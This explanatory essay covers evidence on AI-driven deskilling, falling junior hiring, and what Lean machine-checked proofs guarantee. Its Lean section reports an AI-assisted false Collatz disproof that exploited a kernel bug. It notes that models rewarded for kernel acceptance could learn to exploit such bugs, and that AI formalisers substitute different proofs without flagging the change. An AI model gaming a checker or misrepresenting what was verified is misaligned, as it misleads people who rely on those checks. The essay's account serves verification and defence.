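The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their detection rate afterwards, 36.3%, was still higher than at the start, but their patients in that phase were older and more of them had symptoms. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the doctors performed about as they had at the start, so they had neither learned from the system nor lost skill by using it. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

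The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. An odds ratio compares the odds of finding something afterwards with the odds before, and 1 means no change. The ratio was 0.69 in the Polish study (interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A true ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%, lies inside both intervals. This comparison is loose because the two studies counted different things. The AI also gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help, so they may never have come to rely on it.

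Even if the Polish decline was real, it might not be a loss of skill. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who work with AI tools become less motivated and focused when they make decisions without them. A doctor who looks less carefully could recover as soon as they pay attention again, but one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need practice. Neither study measured recovery. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, says more research is needed to confirm the effect.

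Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a much longer case, a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Scientific American reports that when the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software did not use AI, but in some ways the case is closer to programming than colonoscopy is. Much of accounting follows fixed rules, and the system, like a coding agent, had taken over whole tasks instead of advising on them. But this was a case study, so it does not show how common such forgetting is, or how quickly the accountants could have relearned the work.

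Some parts of a skill may last longer than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual handling largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. In programming, writing a familiar loop resembles manual handling, and working out why a system fails under load resembles diagnosis. If the parallel holds, programmers who delegate for years might still write code that looks fluent but struggle to debug it. The Trio trial also found its largest gap on debugging questions, though its participants were learning something new. The parallel has not been tested in experienced programmers.

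Several other studies concern slower learning rather than loss of skill. Yao cites emergency departments where doctors' learning curves flattened after the departments adopted software that recommends decisions, recruiters who stopped improving once they had a high-quality AI tool, and taxi drivers whom AI route suggestions made more productive but not more skilled.

### When skills grew

Chess is the most encouraging case. Players have trained for decades with computers far stronger than themselves, and Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), whose work Yao summarises, found that this training raised their ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Lower-rated players gained most, and players at world-champion level did not gain. Yao attributes the gain to using the computer as an opponent. Players still had to find every move themselves, and tournaments that ban computers gave them a reason to. A programmer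 can use a coding assistant in a similar way by asking it to find flaws in their solution, but most people at work ask it for the solution.

Customer support is closer to ordinary work. *Generative AI at work*, a set of lecture notes on a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), covers data on 5,172 support workers and more than three million chats. With an AI assistant, the least skilled workers resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). The assistant sometimes failed, and Yao reports that during these outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they had it.

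So these workers had learned something, and they kept the new skill without the tool. How far this applies to programming depends on the skill. A support worker who has seen the right answer to a billing problem twenty times can give it again, and a programmer may pick up a useful idiom from AI-written code in a similar way. But finding an unfamiliar bug requires reasoning that the programmer cannot copy from the last answer. Speed is also a narrow measure of skill, and the outages do not show how the workers would have done on problems the assistant had never handled.

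The patent-law trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) comes closest to the test that programming lacks, because working professionals had an AI for three months and then did a task without it. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that the trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 American firms and gave some of them an AI drafting assistant. Lawyers who did not know who had used the AI graded the work. The AI group's drafts were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days. At the end, everyone reviewed a patent application without AI.

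The AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than seniors', but only the seniors, who had at least seven years' experience, kept an advantage without it. When juniors who had used the AI worked without it, they had both more poor scores and more good ones than juniors who had never had it. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that some juniors learned from the AI while others relied on it instead of learning. The seniors' result contradicts the idea that using AI simply erodes skills, at least over three months.

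Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the trial, and the results would look too good if those who struggled without the AI were more likely to leave. Google paid for the experiment, and six of its researchers were among the authors. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that, by the lawyers' own estimates, the AI saved them about ten minutes on a 112-minute task. People who save that little time are probably still doing most of the thinking, so the results may not apply well to programmers who hand an entire task to an agent.

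A law-school experiment seems to contradict the finding on juniors. *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, in National Law Review, reports that students who used AI to summarise legal sources then did better when they applied those sources to a client's problem without AI. It attributes this to the better summaries they were working from. The result shows that good materials help with the next task, but not that the students could produce such materials themselves.

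Mathematics teachers have already had a similar argument about calculators. Margondai and colleagues report that two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They suggest AI might still be different because a calculator takes over the arithmetic and leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while an LLM can take over both. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

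### Experienced programmers and mathematicians

No published study seems to have measured the unaided skill of experienced programmers before and after a long period of AI use. Margondai and colleagues found that the evidence on deskilling in software engineering consists of data logged by industry tools and programmers' own reports, neither of which measures what a programmer can do alone. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. Studies of programmers often appear elsewhere, so the search does not prove that none exist, but it does show that the field that builds these systems has paid the subject little attention.

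METR's 2025 trial had experienced developers do some tasks with AI and others without it during the same period. It therefore measured how AI changed their speed, not how their own ability had changed over the years.

There appears to be no test of whether research mathematicians lose skills by using LLMs. Systems that settle well-known open problems arrived only in 2026, so mathematicians who delegate proofs to them have had only months to lose any skill. Programmers have had assistants since 2021, but agents that also do the debugging are much newer. An absence of visible loss by late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none will come later.

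Programming at least has the records needed for a proper test. Hundreds of former ICPC contestants have unaided scores from before LLM coding tools existed. Researchers could ask them to sit a comparable contest now and compare those who delegate most of their work with those who still write their own code. The comparison group matters because people stop practising for many reasons. On Codeforces, the median user who had entered by 2018 made 422 practice submissions in the nearly five years before ChatGPT and 49 in the three years after. Many of these users would have got slower even without AI. Research mathematicians have no standard test that they repeat over a career, so researchers would have to measure them now to have a baseline.

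## Where will new experts come from?

The pilots, accountants and programmers in those studies had already become experts, mostly by doing simple work for people who knew more. A new programmer's first job might be to repair the function that fails to recognise 10 as even. An experienced colleague could do it in two minutes, but the beginner may need an afternoon to find the error, work out why the tests missed it and get the repair past a reviewer. A doctoral student in mathematics starts similarly. The supervisor assigns a routine lemma, a small statement needed to prove a larger theorem, and later a thesis problem that is unsolved but that a student might solve in a few years. In both cases, the beginner's mistakes do little harm, somebody experienced sees them, and the next task is slightly harder.

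Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's 1991 work on apprenticeship describes how newcomers join a community as recognised members and move gradually from small tasks at its edge to central ones. Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure" helps explain why struggling with the small tasks matters. He found that learners who tried and failed to solve an unfamiliar problem before being taught the method later understood the method better than learners who were taught first.

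When an employer gives a beginner a small bug to fix, the beginner becomes a slightly better programmer by fixing it. An AI can fix the bug for almost nothing, but then the beginner misses the practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on dividing work between people and AI agents, warns that the tasks beginners learn from are the ones most likely to go to agents. Brookings argues that today's experts direct AI well partly because they spent years developing their judgement, and it forecasts that their successors will not arrive on schedule. The forecast is right only if beginners are losing these tasks and do not find another way to learn.

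### Small jobs in software companies

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates about to look for jobs in March 2026. Most of the seniors said they now did the small jobs themselves with AI. One start-up founder had dismissed many junior engineers in late 2025 and seen no effect on productivity. He could think of nothing a junior did better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription". He had begun his own career with the same kind of work, writing code as told, debugging and testing. He said nobody knew who would become the next senior engineers.

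One senior disagreed, saying that juniors at his large company did much the same work as before and learned much the same things, with AI as an addition. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect beginners there, but they call this tentative because it rests on one person's account.

Another senior's team designed its training deliberately. A newcomer first finds something as small as a missing full stop in a live product, corrects it, and takes the correction through every stage of review and release. The team then assigns larger tasks without explaining how to do them, and eventually asks the newcomer to find a problem and try to solve it. An AI could add the full stop in a second, but the team has the newcomer do it as training.

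The younger participants had not started their careers, so most of what they reported was about university. One had taken two similar courses and got the same grade in both, but felt he had learned much more in the one where AI could not do the assignments. He had tried to work without AI but gave up because his classmates were getting nearly perfect scores. Yu and Moon treat the two courses as almost a controlled comparison, but one student's impression is weaker evidence than that. His account does fit the trials of learning with AI, in which the good work people did with AI often hid how little they had learned.

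*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), a study of thirteen interns and junior developers in Brazil, is more hopeful. It found that participants most often decided whether to use AI by whether they could check the result. One said she used it only for things she already knew how to do. If beginners keep to that rule, they do the unfamiliar work themselves, which is the work that teaches them most. But participants also described learning less deeply, at a time when employers had begun to ask for critical judgement. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the "formative paradox".

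Both studies recruited participants largely through personal contacts, and neither tested what anyone could do unaided. They suggest how beginners might lose practice, but they don't show how many do.

### Mentors in open-source projects

Google Summer of Code has paid newcomers since 2005 to work on open-source software under a mentor, and some later return as mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 discussions on the programme's private mailing list for mentors, then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026. Three of the study's six authors work at Google, which runs the programme.

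Mentors used to judge applicants partly by small starter tasks. AI can now finish those tasks, so completing one is weak evidence of ability. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. Mentors also worried that newcomers could skip the debugging that develops their judgement. One recalled that debugging with a contributor took serious mental effort and helped both of them grow.

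Mentors now spend more time checking submissions and less time teaching. One mentor described contributors who submitted 5,000 lines and expected him to review them within two days. One organisation left the programme because it could not handle the extra work. The supply of experts can therefore shrink even if newcomers want to learn to do the work themselves, because fewer people have time to teach them.

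The amount of checking mentors must do depends on the project's rule on AI-written code. To enforce a ban, they have to prove that an AI wrote the code, which they found close to impossible. If the rule is that contributors must understand what they submit, a mentor can ask "Why did you choose to do it this way?" and "How did you check it?" The mentor can tell from the answers whether the contributor understands the code, and the contributor learns from the conversation. Xing and colleagues recommend this approach but did not measure whether it improves learning. They interviewed no newcomers, so their evidence on how much newcomers learned consists of mentors' impressions. Some mentors also found AI useful for preparing introductory material and giving contributors faster feedback.

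### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

If employers give the small jobs to AI, they have less reason to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could help with, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in both groups had stood at 100 in November 2022, it would now be 89 and 110, and

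$$\frac{89}{110}\approx 0.81 .$$

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, so fewer people are starting the apprenticeship. The figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, so it doesn't measure what has happened to young programmers specifically. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations.

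They also do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work is a better explanation. Beginners take up senior colleagues' time and make up for it later by becoming skilled. When people work from home, supervising beginners is harder and they learn more slowly, so employers gain less by hiring them. One study they cite found that engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback.

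The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by exposure to remote work and to AI have a correlation of 0.77. In a study that measures only exposure to AI, the effect of remote work may therefore look like an effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated them together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

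The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. It suggests the two explanations may be connected, because remote work turned routine office tasks into a form machines could read.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. They report that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline took them below it. The gap has kept widening since, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate their work rather than to help them do it, a pattern that remote work does not obviously predict. The gap also persists when they control for remote work, though they measure the number of young people employed, whereas Lambert and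 Schindler study the junior share of hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, so they could miss any effect of the more capable agents of 2026.

Other evidence counts against a large effect of AI so far. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level headcount by 12% in the two years after adopting it. Firms that are already growing can afford both AI and new staff, so this doesn't show that AI creates entry-level jobs.

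The fall in junior hiring is much better established than its cause, which matters mainly for choosing a remedy. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests that employers redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. That would help less if AI agents had taken over the tasks beginners used to train on.

### Thesis problems in mathematics

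The only evidence for mathematics is a small amount of testimony. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes", affecting young researchers who had little time to adapt. He was describing other people's difficulty, and he did not say how many students had lost a thesis problem.

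Supervisors look for thesis problems that are open but probably solvable with known methods and several years of work. A model trained on the published literature might solve this kind of problem before the student does. If that happens in the third year, the student may have no new result to submit for a doctorate, even after learning most of what they could from the problem.

In a lecture on 9 October, Terence Tao compared open problems to lighthouses that guide exploration, and argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution. If he is right, students could still train on problems that an AI has solved, provided they do not look up the answer and universities find a way to credit the work. Not every young researcher has lost out, since one of OpenAI's October proofs simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, the London postdoc.

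### The augmentation trap

An employer that will need experts in ten years would seem to have a good reason to train them now. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use a mathematical model to explain why it might not. The model follows one worker, whose skill S is the amount he or she can produce unaided. Someone chooses u, the share of the work to delegate to AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Output is

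$$p=(1-u)S+(\alpha+\beta S-\gamma u)\,u .$$

The first part is the worker's own contribution. In the second, α is what the AI adds no matter who uses it, β is how much the worker's skill adds to the AI's work, and γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful, because the easiest tasks go first. Skill changes over time according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\kappa\left[\bar S(1-u)-S\right],$$

where S̄ is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. A worker who delegates half the work drifts towards half of his or her potential.

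The person who chooses u wants to maximise total output over time, but discounts the future at a rate δ. Someone with a short horizon has a high δ. In the simplest case, β = 1, the worker's skill makes no difference to the net gain from AI, and the best choice satisfies

$$\alpha-2\gamma u=\frac{\kappa\bar S}{\delta+\kappa}.$$

The left side is the immediate gain from delegating slightly more, and the right side is the present value of the skill lost by doing so. A higher δ makes the right side smaller, so a manager whose bosses judge each quarter's results will delegate more than a worker planning a long career.

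Caosun and Aral plot this case with κ = 0.3, γ = 1 and S̄ = 1. The run below also sets α = 1 and measures time in years. With δ = 0.1, the worker values output a year away at about 90% of output today. The manager, with δ = 0.5, values it at about 61%. The lost skill therefore counts as 0.75 in the worker's calculation and 0.375 in the manager's. The worker starts at full potential and would produce 1 a year without AI.

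| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work delegated | 12.5% | 31% |
| Output at the start | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Time until output falls below 1 | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Long-run skill (unaided output) | 0.875 | 0.69 |
| Long-run output with AI | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Total value at the worker's δ (10 without AI) | 10.16 | 9.80 |

Both choices raise output at first but eventually lower it. The worker's choice is still worthwhile, because almost seven years of gains outweigh a small permanent loss. The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off than if AI had never arrived, an outcome called the augmentation trap. In this run, the trap occurs when the manager's δ exceeds 0.3. A manager may also ignore the value of the worker's skill in another job, and so delegate even more.

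The model's result for beginners depends on β being below 1, which means AI partly replaces skill. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.4, and ignoring γ, an expert with S = 1 produces 1 alone and 0.9 by delegating to AI. A novice with S = 0.2 produces 0.2 alone and 0.5 with AI. The novice therefore has a strong reason to delegate, gets little practice and remains a novice. In some cases of the model, experienced workers reach their full potential while less experienced ones lose all their skill.

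Much of this follows from untested assumptions. The values in the run are illustrative, not estimated from data. Caosun and Aral cite studies of declining judgement, including one that followed cancer specialists for a year, but these support only the direction of the effect, not the equation. Nothing establishes that delegating half the work halves the skill. If one day of practice a week were enough to maintain a skill, the losses would be far smaller. The model also uses the same rate for learning and forgetting, although Caosun and Aral say the main results hold when the rates differ.

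The equation for skill also omits learning from the AI's work, though some support workers and senior patent lawyers evidently learned this way. α and β also stay fixed, although AI systems have improved quickly. When the worker is the one choosing, an α above 1.25 would raise even long-run output above its level without AI, but the worker's unaided skill would fall further.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a similar feedback loop, in which good results with AI encourage people to delegate more, so they practise less. The main pattern persists even when people can learn from the AI. But the paper describes its model as stylised and not calibrated to real behaviour, so it does not supply the missing measurements.

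Neither model includes the decision to hire a beginner, but a similar conflict of interest arises there, because an employer pays to train someone who may then take the skill to another company. Some industries therefore do not leave practice to employers' judgement. Yu and Moon note that American nuclear regulators require licensed operators to train periodically in simulators, and they want software companies and universities to protect beginners' practice just as deliberately. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes systems that would track junior staff's progress and give them tasks slightly beyond their ability, even though it might be most efficient to send those tasks to an agent.

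## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A shortage of experts would matter less if machines could do the checking that experts do now, and in mathematics Lean already does much of it. When Lean accepts a proof, that is strong evidence that the formal theorem is true. It is no evidence that the theorem means what its author intended, and little evidence that the written proof people read is correct.

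| Question | How people can settle it | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal theorem true? | Run several kernels and list the axioms | Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |
| Does it mean what its author intended? | Read the statement and its definitions | OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem was too weak |
| Is the written proof correct? | Referee it, or compare it with the formal proof step by step | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code contain different arguments |

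### The chain of trust

Someone who downloads a Lean proof has to rule out several flaws that could make it worthless. The simplest is a leftover `sorry` in a file that nobody has read. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly.

The same command exposes an author who has assumed too much. Lean accepts both of these lines:

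```lean
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : ℤ, Even n
theorem three_is_even : Even (3 : ℤ) := shortcut 3
```

The theorem `three_is_even` follows from the axiom `shortcut`, so the kernel accepts it. But `#print axioms three_is_even` lists `shortcut`, so a reader can see that the proof relies on that axiom and establishes nothing.

Most of mathlib rests on three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets people treat related objects as one object, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, without specifying which. Mathematicians routinely use the corresponding principles. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the five main theorems in Alpöge's proof depend on these three axioms and no others.

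A fault in the kernel would be more serious. If a kernel accepts one proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof, it can accept a proof of anything, because everything follows from a contradiction. Independent kernels reduce this risk. Nanoda, by Chris Bailey, is written in Rust, and lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro, is written in Lean. To use one, a person exports the finished proof to a data file and runs the other kernel on it. A separate danger is that a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can tamper with Lean's memory. The export removes this danger because the exported file contains only data.

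A library can also contain a theorem with the right name and the wrong content. Suppose its author defines an integer n to be "even" if some integer i satisfies n = i. Every integer is then even, and the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even becomes trivial. To guard against this, someone writes a short file that contains only the intended statement and imports only Mathlib, and the comparator tool checks that the library proves exactly that statement with the same definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities made this comparison with two independent tools.

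Sutherland's log shows how thorough such a check can be. All 175,187 modules of Alpöge's library compiled, and Lean's kernel then rechecked them all without a rejection. The mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered a definition there. Nanoda accepted the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose employee had announced the proof, but this matters little because others who compiled the library obtained the same export file.

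### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof produced with AI assistance. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

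The disproof was false. According to the Lean developers' account, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The bug concerned inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their values. A family tree, for example, can be a person and a list of family trees. This definition is nested because the new type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nesting by generating a helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its building rules used, the parameter vanished from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`.

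Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks such expressions first. Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. He also rejects proposals to restrict metaprograms, because someone trying to cheat could write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject invalid definitions wherever they come from.

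Nanoda checked the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but it accepted the proof because an unrelated bug of its own let the hidden expression through. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and a corrected version of nanoda had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, but an older version had accepted Kumar's repository. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. According to Lean's (2026) release notes, Comparator offered no protection by itself.

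Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent kernels are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had passed. He compares the stored proofs they need to a spare car that is towed everywhere and also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This partly answers Paulson, though nobody had yet tried to pass off an exploit of those mistakes as a real proof.

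Independent kernels protect better against accidents than against a deliberate search for bugs. If two kernels each missed a random mistake one time in a thousand, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it one time in a million. These odds do not apply to someone who looks for a pair of bugs and builds a proof around them. AI makes that search easier. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find another kernel bug, which Lean (2026) fixed three days before Kumar published. Cheating can also arise without intent to deceive, since developers who reward a model whenever a kernel accepts its proof would also reward it for exploiting a kernel bug.

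The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that both human readers and Claude could tell that Kumar's file cheated. It also reports that Kumar used the bug to publicise his company, which relies on a different verified checker that he co-wrote. One participant in the discussion predicts that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both AI and humans, and another disagrees.

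The developers have since added kernels that come with their own proofs of correctness. The main example in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the non-profit that develops Lean. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is contradictory or the software that compiles and runs con-leche has a fault. To guard against such a fault, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with a verification tool that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm.

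One command now rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. The argument for con-leche is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof of correctness. Faults can also lie below the kernel. A later release of Lean fixed a memory error that someone could have extended into a proof of `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. De Moura adds that external kernels cannot yet handle the largest developments, one of which has more than 50 million lines. But con-leche, con-ron and several other kernels accepted the Riemann proof, which has 17 million lines. A false result could pass all of these kernels only if they shared a fault.

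### Does the theorem mean what its author intended?

This question was fairly easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. Mathlib's version excludes the well-understood family of zeros and also the point s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so mathlib assigns it a conventional value. Excluding s = 1 keeps that value from affecting the conjecture.

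Such conventions can make a meaningless sentence provable. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a textbook that defines m as the least natural number n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(m + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so neither m nor r exists, and the remark is meaningless.

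A translation into Lean can hide this mistake. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Then m becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Mathlib also has a stricter function, `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a suitable number exists. A translator who used it would have discovered the textbook's mistake.

The risk grows when an AI writes the statements as well as the proofs. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at some of the results. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a reader could not find one without a fatal error. Another reader found that the proved results in the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in mathlib. These are forum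 comments on particular books, not an audit of all 26. But Lean had accepted the code, and Meta had also checked that it was faithful to the textbooks, mostly with other AI systems.

### Two proofs that changed on the way into Lean

Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Alpöge published no conventional written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so there was nothing to compare with the formal proof. More often, an author has a written proof and wants Lean to confirm it. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, two short written proofs and asked it to translate each into Lean code that compiles.

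The theorem in their first example is that, for every real number x ≥ −1,

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The written proof claims that −1 is a double root of p and 1 a single root, so that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. Both claims are false. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x + 1)² gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial, and x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. At x = 0 the supposed factorisation gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The theorem is nevertheless true, because the roots have the opposite multiplicities:

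$$p(x)=x^2(x-1)-(x-1)=(x^2-1)(x-1)=(x-1)^2(x+1).$$

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1.

ChatGPT found the correct multiplicities and returned a correct Lean proof, which Lean accepted. A proof along these lines can be very short:

```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
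  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line that begins with `have` contains the factorisation. If ChatGPT had kept the wrong factorisation there, `ring` would have failed, and the user would have learned that the written proof was wrong. Because ChatGPT corrected it, someone who knows only that the code compiled could believe that Lean had confirmed the written proof.

In their second example the written proof is correct. The trace of a square matrix, tr, is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, and the theorem is that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for every real symmetric matrix A. The proof changes to a basis of perpendicular eigenvectors, in which A has its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This change does not affect the trace, so

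$$\operatorname{tr}(A^2)=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}a_{ji}=\sum_i\lambda_i^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

ChatGPT's Lean proof never changes the basis. It keeps the original entries and uses the symmetry of A, which means that aⱼᵢ = aᵢⱼ:

$$\operatorname{tr}(A^2)=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}a_{ji}=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

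A reader of the written argument learns that the trace of A² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The Lean argument extends easily to any real matrix B, symmetric or not, because tr(BᵀB), where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns exchanged, is the sum of the squares of B's entries. Someone who wanted Lean to confirm the eigenvalue argument has a correct proof of the same theorem, but Lean has not checked that argument.

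Such changes are predictable, given how AI systems formalise proofs. The AI drafts Lean code with the written proof as a guide, then revises it after each error until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. No step checks that the Lean proof follows the written one. If the written proof contains a real error, code that keeps the error will never pass, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

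### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One of their examples, Lemma 8.6, concerns functions F(y₁, y₂) that repeat with period 1 in both directions and average zero. For each such F, the lemma needs a function φ, also averaging zero, that satisfies

$$(\sqrt2-1)\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial y_1}+\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial y_2}=F .$$

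If N stands for the operation on the left, then φ = N⁻¹F. Both versions bound φ and its derivatives in terms of F and its derivatives. Let ‖G‖ with the subscript Cʳ be the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two bounds are

$$\text{paper: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}} .$$

The paper's bound on m derivatives of φ uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean bound uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker.

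The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation divides the size of each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Because √2 is irrational, this number is zero only for k = (0, 0), but it can be very small, so dividing by it can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, however, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Combining the three factors gives

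$$(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^{m}\,(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}=(1+|k|)^{-3} .$$

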